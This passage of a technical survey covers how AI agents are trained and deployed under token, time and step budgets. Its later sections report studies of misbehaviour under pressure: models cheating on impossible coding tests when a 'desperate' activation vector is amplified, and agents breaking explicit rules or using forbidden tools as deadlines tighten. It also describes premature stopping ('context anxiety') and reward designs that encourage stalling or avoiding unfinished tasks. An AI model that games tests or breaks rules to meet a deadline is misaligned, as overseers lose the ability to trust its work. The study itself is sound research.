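Most of the improvement came from imitation. The time reward added nothing on MATH and about 7 points on AIME, or two problems out of 30. Its main benefit may have been to preserve what the model had already learned, because reinforcement learning without a time limit undid all of the gain on MATH and most of it on AIME.

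On AIME, TimelyLM-8B finished 16 problems on time to Qwen3-8B's 9, but got only two more right (10 versus 8). Accuracy rose more on the easier MATH problems, from 42% to 52%.

Across all the time limits, TimelyLM-8B averaged 78.0% on MATH, compared with 71.2% for Qwen3-8B and 82.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On GPQA it averaged 49.5%, compared with 37.5% for Qwen3-8B and 71.0% for GPT-5.1. These comparisons are rough, because Ma and colleagues based each model's limits on how long it took with no limit, so slower models got more seconds.

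The gains on the other tasks were much larger, but they are weak evidence that TimelyLM-8B learned to use time better, because practice on those particular tasks could explain most of the improvement. The model identified leaves with 93.9% accuracy, compared with 32.0% for Qwen3-8B and 72.0% for the best larger model. Its average score on the game *Zork* rose from 2.3 to 27.5. All four test games were among the 16 used in training, and the reinforcement learning appears to have used the same four machine-learning tasks as the evaluation, with accuracy on their test sets as the reward.

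### Does the reward encourage filling the time?

The reward gives an agent that already has a right answer a reason to wait. In the 48-second example, an agent that reaches the answer after 24 seconds earns 0.10 more if it waits until 40 seconds to submit it. Waiting raises its expected reward as long as the chance of running over the limit is below about 10%. The incentive is much weaker near the deadline because the reward curve flattens. Waiting from 40 seconds to 47 is worthwhile only if the added risk is below about 1.3%.

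TimelyLM-8B reasoned for longer when it had more time, while the length of the Qwen models' reasoning barely changed. But it didn't always use all the time it had. In one published example, it answered an easy geometry problem in 1.36 seconds when the limit was 5.31. In the games, longer limits led to higher scores, so the bonus and the task encouraged the same behaviour. In the machine-learning tasks, the first few rounds of code largely determined the result, and extra time was mostly wasted.

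Sun and colleagues rewarded their search agent for leaving some of its budget unused. Part of the bonus for a right answer was the fraction of the budget saved, which is 0.6 for an agent that uses two of its five searches and 0 for one that uses all five. They reduced the bonus on questions that most attempts got wrong, so that the agent wouldn't search too little on hard ones.

The bonus risks making the agent stop too early, but this was rare. On one question set, the agent got 77 questions wrong that a version without the bonus got right, and it had searches left on 41 of them. It got 417 questions right that the other version got wrong.

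A developer who pays for each search would want a bonus for saving, but one who only needs the best answer by a deadline may need no bonus. One of the simplest rewards Lamb and colleagues tested gives 1 for any success within the budget and 0 for everything else, so the agent has no reason to hurry or to wait.

### Runs that hit the cap

Training needs a cap even when the task has no deadline, and developers have to decide what the capped runs should contribute to learning.

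Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Two finish with a right answer, two with a wrong one, and four hit the cap. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group's average, which determines how strongly a simple version of GRPO encourages or discourages that attempt.

| Treatment of capped attempts | Right | Wrong | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
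| Count them as failures | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Leave them out completely | +0.50 | −0.50 | No update |
| Keep them in the average but not in the update | +0.75 | −0.25 | No update |

Counting every attempt that hits a limit as a failure is simple, but it can punish good work when the agent runs out of time. In *SWE-Master*, about 20% of early runs hit a limit and earned no reward, and training eventually collapsed. Around 24% of those runs already contained a working fix that the agent hadn't submitted. The developers changed the software to submit the current code when a run hit the limit, and a working fix then earned half the usual reward.

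Training can still work when runs that exhaust their turns or tokens get zero reward. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule along with several other corrections to the training, and its 4-billion-parameter model went from solving 47.4% of problems on SWE-bench Verified to 62.0%.

A side effect of leaving capped attempts out completely is that the model does better by never finishing a task it can't solve. As the table shows, a wrong answer lowers the reward by 0.5, while hitting the cap doesn't lower it. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) showed that if PPO ignores capped runs in both the policy and the critic, it maximises the average reward among finished runs. By that measure, a policy that finishes 10% of its runs and gets 80% of those right is better than one that finishes 90% and gets half of those right, even though the first solves 8% of tasks and the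 second 45%. In one of the paper's coding experiments, the share of capped runs approached 100% while the reward among finished runs kept rising.

To fix this, Zhou and colleagues left capped runs out of the policy update but kept them in the critic's training. The critic then predicts a lower return for each task, so finishing looks better than average. The last row of the table shows the same method applied to GRPO, where finished attempts average +0.25, compared with 0 in the row above. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) used the GRPO version for search agents.

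Other results suggest that whether exclusion helps depends on why runs hit the cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that excluding capped runs helped with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and hurt with one of about 32,000. A short cap stops many sound answers, so penalising them adds noise. An answer still unfinished at 32,000 tokens is more likely to have gone wrong. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports no benefit from exclusion and an increase in overlong answers, many of which may have been repetitive. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), so many good runs hit the cap that excluding them discarded most of the data, and learning stalled until the cap was raised.

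### Gradual penalties and their successors

*DAPO* (2025), a training method for reasoning models, introduced a length penalty that starts before an answer reaches the token cap. With a cap of 20,000 tokens and a penalty window covering the last 4,000, the penalty would be 0 at 16,000 tokens, 0.5 at 18,000 and 1 at 20,000. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1 before the penalty, so a right answer of 18,000 tokens would still score 0.5.

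Lamb and colleagues adapted this to budgets that change from one episode to the next. Their penalty starts at the budget and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at twice the budget, so a success that uses 1.5 times its budget earns 0.75 instead of 1. They compared this reward with nine others in eight experiments, counting only successes within budget. The table shows how far, on average, five of the ten rewards fell below the best reward at each budget.

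| Treatment of runs that go over budget | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalty grows with the overrun, adapted from DAPO | 14.0 |
| Stop the run at the budget | 7.6 |
| Let the run continue, then score it −1 | 6.0 |
| Let the run continue, then score it 0 | 3.3 |
| Growing penalty plus an adjustable fixed one | 2.9 |

The adjustable penalty rises for any budget that the agent exceeds more than 5% of the time. When all the attempts fail and go over budget, the growing part still ranks them, while the model would learn nothing from a flat score of 0. Even so, the flat score did almost as well. Most comparisons used one training run per reward, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 means little.

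Training can stop a run at the budget or let it continue for no reward. Neither option rewards a late success, but letting the run continue means the update can also discourage what the agent did after the budget ran out. This takes more computing power. A score of −1 for going over budget, which Lamb and colleagues trace to the Kimi K3 model, generally produced the agents most likely to stay within budget, but those agents solved fewer tasks. They may have become too cautious near the limit.

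### What the agent learns if it can't see the cap

Suppose the cap varies and an agent's usual approach to a task takes 30 turns, so it succeeds under a cap of 40 and fails under a cap of 20. If the agent sees the cap, it can learn a shorter approach for the lower one. Otherwise it gets conflicting feedback, as the time-blind robots did, and can at most learn a compromise, such as keeping all its runs fairly short. A gradual penalty makes the feedback less abrupt, but an agent that can't see the cap still has to use the same compromise under every cap.

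Excluding runs that hit the cap from training gives an agent that sees the cap no reason to respond to it. Excluding them may be reasonable if the agent doesn't see the cap and the cap exists only in training, because this doesn't discourage long runs that the agent could finish in deployment. But the agent still learns nothing from its longest attempts.

Two other methods avoid that loss. *AgentMath* (2025) pauses an unfinished run and resumes it in a later round of training, which also made training more than twice as fast. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an estimated reward to runs that it stops to save computing power, much as partial-episode bootstrapping does for simulated robots. Runs that reach the task's own interaction limit get the ordinary reward.

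### Budgets outside the training range

Lamb and colleagues trained the larger AppWorld model with budgets of 10 to 29 steps and tested it with budgets of 4 to 36. When trained with the better rewards, it still outperformed both the untrained model and the agent trained with the plain reward at budgets it had not trained on. On a harder set of tasks with unfamiliar apps, its success within budget continued to rise as the budget increased beyond 29 steps.

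The models also kept much of their advantage on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks they had not trained on. Budgets there ranged from 2 to 14 steps, and most were smaller than any used in training. The models transferred better than the one Lin and colleagues trained to estimate its remaining needs. However, Lamb and colleagues kept the same coding interface and nearly the same instructions, so the agents worked on the new tasks in much the same way as before.

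The evidence for longer budgets is weaker. Sun and colleagues' agent, trained with up to five searches, improved from about 40% to 42% on Bamboogle when it was allowed eight. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gain is two or three more correct answers. Neither study tested a budget several times larger than those in training. An agent that has learned to divide up 29 steps may not use 300 well, because it might need to keep notes or start again after a failed attempt.

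None of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues tested kept every run within its budget, even at the budgets used in training, so enforcing a strict limit still requires a hard cap.

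## How do deployed systems tell an agent what it has left?

In deployed systems, software usually writes the remaining token count into the agent's input, either after each tool call or when usage passes a set level. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered such signals, but most were in beta or off by default. They also offered enforced caps, which didn't always come with a signal.

### Context awareness

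Some of Anthropic's models have a feature called context awareness, which tracks how much of the context window is left. On every request, Anthropic's servers put the size of the window in the system prompt. After each tool call, they add a line giving the tokens used and remaining, such as 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000 remaining. Developers don't have to turn the feature on. In its June 2026 documentation, Anthropic said it had trained these models to keep working until the window runs out instead of guessing how much is left.

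The feature now covers fewer models. Anthropic's June documentation listed Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. By November, Anthropic had removed Sonnet 4.6 from the list without giving a reason, and had marked Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on its own platforms. It directs developers who want to give a model an explicit budget to a different feature, task budgets.

Context awareness measures the space left in the context window, which may have little to do with how much work the agent can still do. When the window is nearly full, software can replace the older history with a summary, a step called compaction, and the agent can continue in the freed space. An agent with 5,000 tokens left may therefore have hours of work ahead of it. A spending limit may also be about to stop an agent that still has 150,000 tokens left.

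### Task budgets

A task budget is an advisory token allowance that covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output in response to one user message, which can take many requests. The developer sets the total, and Anthropic's servers insert a countdown that updates as the model generates text and reads tool results. A separate effort setting controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step, although the model also reasons less as its budget runs down.

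The beta version available in November 2026 dates from March. Anthropic supports it on Claude Fable 5.2 and most of its other recent models, but not on Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. Those three don't have context awareness either, so a developer who wants a remaining-budget signal on them has to build one, as Liu and colleagues did. Anthropic's guides to the two features report no tests of how much either one helps.

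The security audit in Anthropic's documentation starts with a budget of 100,000 tokens and uses it as follows.

| Request | Input sent | New tool results | Text generated | Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | None | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 7,800 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

The countdown falls only by the number of new tokens, not by the history resent with each request, which makes a large difference in longer runs. If an agent adds 6,000 new tokens on each of 16 requests, the countdown falls by 96,000, while the software resends 720,000 tokens of history.

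Counting only new text probably makes the countdown easier for a model to use, because a 3,000-token tool result lowers it by 3,000 whether the result arrives early or late. But it is a poor guide to cost, because the developer also pays for resent history, which the countdown leaves out.

A new message from the user starts a fresh budget, but the countdown currently also counts earlier exchanges that remain in the context. If the model has used up a budget of 100,000 tokens and the user replies "Continue.", a second budget of 100,000 could start with almost nothing left, so the developer would have to set a larger total.

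### When software summarises the history

Compaction replaces earlier text, which the server would otherwise count, with a summary. If Anthropic's server writes the summary, the tokens already used on the task still count against the budget. If the developer's software writes it, the server receives a shorter history with no record of what came before, and the countdown goes back up.

To prevent this, the developer can send the remaining budget along with the total. In Anthropic's example, the agent has used 45,000 of its 128,000 tokens before the summary, so the developer sends 83,000. The developer should keep sending 83,000 on later requests, because the server subtracts new tokens itself. If the agent then uses another 10,000 tokens (ignoring the summary, which also counts), the countdown should show 73,000. If the developer also lowered the number to 73,000, the server would subtract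 the same 10,000 again and the model would see 63,000.

### Keeping the prompt cache

Lowering the number on every request also defeats prompt caching. A provider can store its processing of the start of an input and reuse it, at a lower price, when a later request begins with exactly the same text. The budget is part of the input, so when the number changes, the provider can't reuse any stored processing that includes the old number. Anthropic therefore advises developers to set the budget once and leave the counting to the server. If the user asks for more work partway through, the developer can raise the total, but the cached text containing the old total no longer matches.

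Developers who build their own trackers face the same problem. If a tracker updates a number near the top of a 50,000-token conversation, the provider has to process almost all of the conversation again. Adding a new line at the end instead leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the provider can reuse the processing it has already done. But the old counts stay in the context, so the agent has to use the latest one.

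### Choosing the size of the budget

Anthropic recommends running a representative sample of tasks without a budget and measuring the tokens each task uses, counting both the text generated across all its requests and the tool results. It suggests starting with a budget at the 99th percentile, the amount that only one run in a hundred exceeds, and then testing higher and lower budgets. Twenty runs are too few for this, because the 99th percentile of such a small sample is practically its longest run.

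A budget set at the average would be too small for many ordinary runs, since token use varies widely even between runs on the same problem. A budget set at the 99th percentile of token use gives nearly every run enough tokens, which should also reduce the risk that the agent wraps up too early. Budgets used in training, such as Lamb and colleagues', need to be smaller.

Anthropic's minimum task budget is 20,000 tokens, more than the whole security audit used. Many budgets that researchers test, such as BAGEN's 2,500 tokens for Sokoban puzzles, are too small for this feature.

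### Enforced caps

A model can exceed its task budget, so Anthropic suggests also setting `max_tokens`, which cuts off the model's output at a fixed length. But that limit applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes ten requests with a limit of 64,000 tokens could still generate 640,000. To cap the whole run, the developer also has to limit the number of requests or the money spent.

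Anthropic's software for building agents lets developers limit a run's turns and dollar spending, but neither limit is set by default. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a run that reaches either limit returns an error to the developer's program instead of a final answer. The dollar limit includes spending by helper agents. Once it is reached, the main agent can't start another helper, and the software stops any still running in the background.

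A milder kind of cap pauses the agent. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide published on July 23, demonstrates one in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. Avilla asked an agent to write a brief about a software market, told it to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete, and capped its spending at 10 cents. The software paused the agent after 11 tool calls and about 14 seconds, when it had spent 12 cents and hadn't written anything. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

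The agent overspent by 2 cents because the software checks the total only between requests to the model. It calculates the total from public list prices, so a customer with a discount pays less than that. The pause preserves the agent's files and conversation, so the agent can continue from the same state if someone raises the cap. In reinforcement-learning terms, this is closer to a truncation than a termination. If nobody raises the cap, the customer has paid 12 cents without getting a brief.

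Even with a countdown, the agent could not have written the full brief for 10 cents, since the work turned out to cost 18 times as much, but it might have written a short one. This is the main reason to use an advisory budget and an enforced cap together. The advisory budget gives the agent a chance to leave something useful, and the cap limits the bill if the agent carries on anyway. The advisory figure should be the lower of the two, so that an agent that runs slightly over it can still finish its report. For example, a developer who enforces a cap of 100,000 tokens might tell the agent it has 80,000.

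Anthropic doesn't support task budgets in Managed Agents, so a developer can't combine them with this session cap. Avilla's guide doesn't mention telling the agent about the cap. The developer could state the cap in the agent's instructions, but the agent would still have to estimate its own spending.

### Goals in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work under a token budget and be told how much of it is left. Willison reports in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) that a version released in April lets the user set a goal, and the agent works until it judges the goal complete or uses up a token budget. The software adds a new prompt at the end of a turn to keep the agent going. Vaughan writes in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026) that this prompt gives the elapsed time, the tokens used, the total budget and the tokens remaining.

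When the budget runs out, the software adds a different prompt. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that the agent should then stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and identify the next useful step. Avilla's agent lacked this final summary. OpenAI treats reaching the limit as separate from completing the goal. The agent may mark a goal complete only with evidence, such as passing tests, and only the system can mark a goal as stopped by its budget.

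### A budget that several agents share

A second Codex feature, the rollout budget, covers a main agent and all its helpers. An OpenAI developer describes it in a code change merged on June 18, 2026 (rka-oai, *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)*). Every agent subtracts the tokens it uses from one shared balance. Each agent receives the balance with its first request, and again whenever the group has used another 10% of the budget, the default interval. If three helpers each use 10,000 tokens, the main agent's balance falls by 30,000 even if it has used none itself. The main agent could not work this out from its own context window, so a signal is especially useful when the budget is shared.

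Between reminders, the last figure an agent received may be out of date. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, the group can use almost 10,000 more before the next reminder. *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later version in which the developer chooses the balances that trigger a reminder. Setting them at 50,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 5,000, for example, would give the agents more frequent updates near the end, when the amount left is most likely to change the best action.

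The developer can also weight generated text and input differently. In one of rka-oai's examples, a generated token counts in full and an input token counts as a tenth. Input that the provider reuses from its cache doesn't count. Leaving aside the standing instructions, the security audit would use about 15,400 weighted tokens with these weights. With the default weights, which count both types in full, it would use about 19,000, the same as under Anthropic's rule. But if the cache failed and the resent history counted as new input, the total would be nearly 36,000, so a fault outside the agent's control can use up its budget.

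The software adds each reminder at the end of the conversation, so the earlier text doesn't change and can still be cached. After compaction, it restates the remaining budget below the summary. An automated code reviewer pointed out that a reminder could disappear if the user rolled the conversation back. rka-oai changed the software to send a new reminder in that case, but didn't restore the used tokens, because the agents had already done the work. The reviewer also warned that resuming a saved run could reset the count, so the agent would be told it had its full budget again. The published discussion doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed this.

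A further change stops the agents when the shared balance runs out. According to *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), responses already in progress finish first. The rollout budget is therefore both a signal and a hard cap. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration, describes it as under development and off by default.

A Codex test release from the same day also added support for tracking the current time and sending time-based reminders, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2* (2026).

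### What the user sees and the model doesn't

Coding tools often show the user, but not the model, how much context is left. Codex displays this figure in a status line by default. In September 2026, OpenAI added an experimental mode that also gives the figure to the model with each request. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0*, reports that this mode is off by default and includes a tool for starting a new context window. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, the agent can also save notes and retrieve older history, so it no longer depends only on repeated summaries that lose detail. The agent therefore has a way to act on the figure, unlike Search-R1 in the *ContextBudget* tests.

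Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also shows context use in a status line that the model can't see, according to *context-awareness*, hesreallyhim's documentation for a plugin that gives the model this information. Anthropic doesn't support task budgets in Claude Code either. The plugin adds three figures to the model's input: the percentage of the context window used, the rate of use, and a rough number of tool calls left. If an agent has 60,000 tokens left and its recent calls have added about 3,000 each, it has room for about 20 more calls. An agent can plan around 20 calls more easily than around 60,000 tokens, but the estimate will be wrong if the next call returns a very long file.

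## When does a budget signal make behaviour worse?

A budget signal makes behaviour worse when an agent treats a limit as the end of its task, even though it could keep working past it. Developers at two companies saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stopped work early as its context window filled. A signal about a real deadline can also do harm, because it lets an agent choose actions whose bad effects come after the deadline. There is less direct evidence that a shrinking budget leads agents to cheat or break rules, because most of the experiments also changed several other things.

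### Stopping early

Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, in September 2025 to use Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), this was the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and was quicker to settle on a fix and finish the task. It also took shortcuts and left work incomplete, even with plenty of room remaining. Cognition calls this "context anxiety".

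An agent nearing a hard cap should wrap up. If the software uses compaction, however, a full context window need not end the run, so the agent should save its notes and carry on.

Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that it gave these wrong estimates very precisely. The cause is unclear, since Anthropic's context-awareness feature should have given the model a correct count after each tool call. A developer reading the agent's reasoning could mistake a precise guess, such as 23,400 tokens, for a measurement.

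Cognition doesn't report how often the model stopped early or how many tasks failed as a result. The closest estimate of the effect comes from a controlled experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, where announcing a token cap lowered coding agents' results by about 3 to 4 points. That experiment used real caps, so it measured a slightly different effect.

Cognition found that a prompt at the start of the conversation was not enough to stop the model from wrapping up too soon, but that repeating the reminder at both the beginning and the end of the prompt helped. The model also worked normally when Cognition switched on a version with a one-million-token window and capped its use at 200,000 tokens. After 190,000 tokens, a model with the ordinary window has 10,000 left, while one with the larger window appears to have 810,000. Under the cap, the apparent remainder never falls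 below 80% of the window.

An Anthropic engineer who built software for long coding runs reports that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early so often that summarising the history was not enough. The team instead cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a structured handover describing the state of the work and the next steps. These resets solved the problem, but they made the system slower and more complicated, used extra tokens, and left the new agent knowing only what the handover contained.

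### What a false number costs

The one-slot queue of cars roughly illustrates what an agent loses when its count of remaining steps is wrong. A driver should overtake with one step left and wait with more. A driver whose counter never drops below two always waits, so it fails to overtake on its last step. A driver whose counter always shows one overtakes even when it has more steps left and should wait.

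| Steps really left | Success with a true count | Count too high | Count too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.90% | 88.9% |

A signal that understates the remaining budget does most of its damage far from a real deadline. Sonnet 4.5 was in this position, acting as though it had little room when it had a lot. A signal that overstates the budget does its damage close to a real deadline. If Devin's software summarises the history at 200,000 tokens and the agent continues, there is no deadline at that point, so inflating the window does little harm. If the run ended there, the agent would lose its work without warning.

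The inflated window may also have smaller drawbacks. Cognition noticed that the model wrote more notes for itself near the end of its window, so it will probably write fewer if the end always appears far away. This was acceptable for Cognition because the notes were often incomplete and Cognition's own memory system worked better. The model also ran more tool calls in parallel early in the window and became more cautious as it neared the limit. With an inflated window, it may never become cautious, and may therefore fill the real 200,000 tokens sooner.

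Inflating the remaining-token count during training would be riskier. An agent learns from its training runs how the count relates to the cut-off. If runs often end when the count still shows 800,000 tokens left, the agent has reason to ignore the count, even when it is accurate.

### Telling the agent what happens at the limit

A developer can often get the same benefit with a true statement. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling the model that the software will compact its context automatically, so it should not stop over token concerns. The suggested prompt also includes an instruction to save progress before the window refreshes, and ends with "Never artificially stop any task early regardless of the context remaining." Anthropic gave the same advice in its 2025 guide to Sonnet 4.5 and has kept it through several generations of models.

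This prompt corrects the agent's mistake about what the limit means and keeps the useful part of the signal, the cue to save notes. But it is true only when the software compacts the context or the agent can continue from saved files. Under a hard cap, an agent that followed it would work until the software cut it off. Another of Anthropic's sample prompts, for tasks that span several context windows, encourages the model to use all its context but warns it not to run out with significant uncommitted work.

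### Do newer models still do this?

Newer Claude models still stop early, but less often. The same engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", and dropped the context resets. The agents then ran as one continuous session, with automatic summaries when the context window filled.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a milder form in a later model. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or cuts back its work. This happens most often when the software shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing explicit context counts where they can, and otherwise to add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining."

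This is the clearest published advice against a remaining-budget signal, although Anthropic also offers such a signal, the task budget. The two are compatible because the advice concerns space in the context window, while a task budget tells the model how many tokens the developer wants it to spend. Anthropic's guides report no test of whether models reliably treat the two countdowns differently. The reassurance also has to be true, because telling an agent with 5,000 tokens left and no compaction that it has ample context would have the same effect as inflating the window.

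Agents sometimes stop early for reasons unrelated to a countdown. Late in a long session, Fable 5 may announce its next action and end its turn without taking it, or ask for permission it doesn't need. Anthropic says a reply such as "continue" is enough to restart it. Developers can check whether the countdown is causing early stops by comparing runs with and without it.

### Desperation and cheating

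Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a possible cause of bad behaviour under a tight budget. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they studied how the model represents 171 emotions. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, then averaged the model's internal activations over the stories. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, along with patterns common in neutral text, to get a direction in the activations, or vector, for that emotion. They stress that an active vector doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

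The researchers then looked at which vectors were active while the model worked. In one coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The "happy" vector had been active just before, when the model wrote that the user wanted to continue, and it fell when the model mentioned the tokens. This is a single transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration. The model still had several tasks to finish, so the low budget may not have been the only cause.

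In a separate experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the "desperate" vector affects cheating. They used seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, with a time limit of one fifth of what Python's built-in function needed for 100,000 numbers. The model could report that the task was impossible, or it could cheat. One way to cheat was to use a formula that worked for the evenly spaced numbers in the test lists but would give wrong sums for other lists.

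The researchers added the vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, at up to a tenth of the activations' usual size. The model cheated about 5% of the time with the most subtracted and about 70% with the most added. On the list task, the unaltered model cheated 30% of the time. Adding half the maximum amount raised this to 100%, and subtracting half lowered it to 0%. A "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with cheating falling from about 65% with the most subtracted to 10% with the most added.

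The cheating experiment did not test whether a low budget leads the model to cheat by making it desperate, because the researchers changed the desperation vector directly and did not vary a token budget. A token count might naturally change the vector much less than the researchers did. A proper test would give the model the same impossible tasks with different amounts of budget apparently left, and measure both the vector and the cheating. If a low budget raised both, the researchers could then subtract the vector and check whether the extra cheating went away.

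If the link exists, it may be hard to spot from the agent's text. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector, the model could cheat while its reasoning still read as calm and methodical. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, suggests monitoring the vectors as an early warning of bad behaviour. This requires access to the model's activations, which most developers who build agents on a commercial model don't have.

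### Breaking rules to finish

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, measured rule-breaking directly by putting agents under pressure and counting violations. The tasks covered travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medicine, and had strict rules that conflicted with the goal. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. After several searches, it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It then reasoned that the urgency justified an exception and booked a flight.

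The table shows the average share of applicable rules that the agents followed. The last column shows the results with a remedy that Jiang and Tang call pressure isolation, where the agent's planner doesn't receive the urgent messages or deal directly with the failing tools.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure, with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% |
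| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

High pressure lowered rule-following by 13 to 22 points in these models. GPT-4o reached its goal more often under high pressure (69.0% of the time, up from 60.9%), which fits the idea that it was breaking rules to do so, but Gemini reached its goal less often. Isolation recovered 9 points of rule-following for Gemini but only 2 or 3 for the others. When GPT-4o was asked to criticise its own plan before acting, its rule-following fell slightly further than it did without that step.

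We can't tell from these figures what a countdown does, because "high pressure" combined urgent language with tasks that were sometimes impossible under the rules. The Tokyo example is better evidence, because Jiang and Tang also gave the agent the same impossible journey without the urgent language. In that version, the agent apologised and reported that no permitted route was available. This suggests that urgency itself matters, but it is one case.

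*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents under six kinds of pressure, including deadlines and resource limits. In each of 979 scenarios, the agent had two tools for its task, a safe one and a dangerous one that its instructions clearly forbade. The safe tool always returned an error. Until the agent switched to the forbidden tool, it received messages of increasing pressure, up to a maximum of twelve. In the time version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. In the resource version, five things got worse, including the cost of tools, which left the agent with a single call by the end.

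On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios by the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0%. OpenAI's o3, the most resistant model, used it in about 2% of scenarios without pressure messages. Nearly all the models described the forbidden tool as unsafe when asked, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the result.

The 46.9% overstates the effect of pressure, though, because agents under pressure also had more chances to fail, and the score counts any agent that uses the forbidden tool even once. Agents with a constant 4% chance of using it at each of the 13 stages, whatever the messages contained, would still score 41%. Sehwag and colleagues do report that many agents gave in soon after the first message, which a constant small chance wouldn't explain. But a fair comparison would give another group of agents the same errors and number of turns, with neutral messages.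 The deadline messages also mentioned heavy losses and came from increasingly senior people, so the effect of the deadline alone is unknown.

Pressure doesn't always lead to rule-breaking. *GAIN* (2026) gave models workplace decisions in which they could follow a rule, break it, or refer the matter to a person. GPT-5 referred 31.3% of cases without pressure and between 54% and 72% under various kinds of pressure. When the pressure was a personal incentive, GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models almost never broke the rule. The pressures tested include social influence and personal gain, so the results are only indirect evidence about budgets.

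The models in these three studies are all old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may respond differently. Still, the results suggest some simple precautions. A developer who shows an agent a tight budget can also tell it that an unfinished task is an acceptable result, and give it a way to report one. If breaking a rule would do serious harm, the software should block the action, just as it enforces a hard cap on spending. Jiang and Tang tried having a checker review plans before the agent acted, but in early tests this improved results by only 3.2%.

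### Costs that arrive after the deadline

An agent can also behave badly at a deadline even when it is neither confused nor under pressure. If its score covers only what happens before the limit, the highest-scoring policy may include actions that cause trouble afterwards, such as the Hopper's dive. A countdown makes this easier because the agent can tell exactly when consequences will stop affecting its score.

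Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse a related case in which an agent must stop when its budget reaches zero, and any loss beyond that point falls on someone else. They compare this to the limited liability of a company, whose owners don't have to pay all its debts if it goes bankrupt.

In their example, the budget is a user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a dissatisfied one takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant has one answer left to give and can choose between three. (Asking for more detail always earns 1 point.)

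| Answer | Chance of each outcome | True average | Average for an agent with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 point for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% gain 10, 10% lose 20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% gain 10, 5% lose 100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But an agent with 10 points left can't lose more than 10, so it would lose the same amount whether the penalty was 20 or 100. It therefore chooses the very detailed answer, which has the better chance of a gain. With these numbers, it would make the same choice whenever it had fewer than 50 points left.

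With more rounds to come, the agent also has a reason to be careful, because running out of patience would end its chance of earning anything later. Ornia and colleagues show that this counteracts the incentive to gamble. That incentive is strongest near the end of the agent's horizon, when it has little future reward to protect.

### Adding a terminal value

The remedy is to score the state in which the agent leaves things. Backward induction normally starts from V₀(s) = 0, which makes every final state equally good. The designer can instead set

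V₀(s) = g(s)

where g(s), the terminal value, is an estimate of everything that will follow from ending in state s. The rest of the calculation doesn't change. On the last step, the agent now maximises its immediate reward plus the terminal value of the state it moves to.

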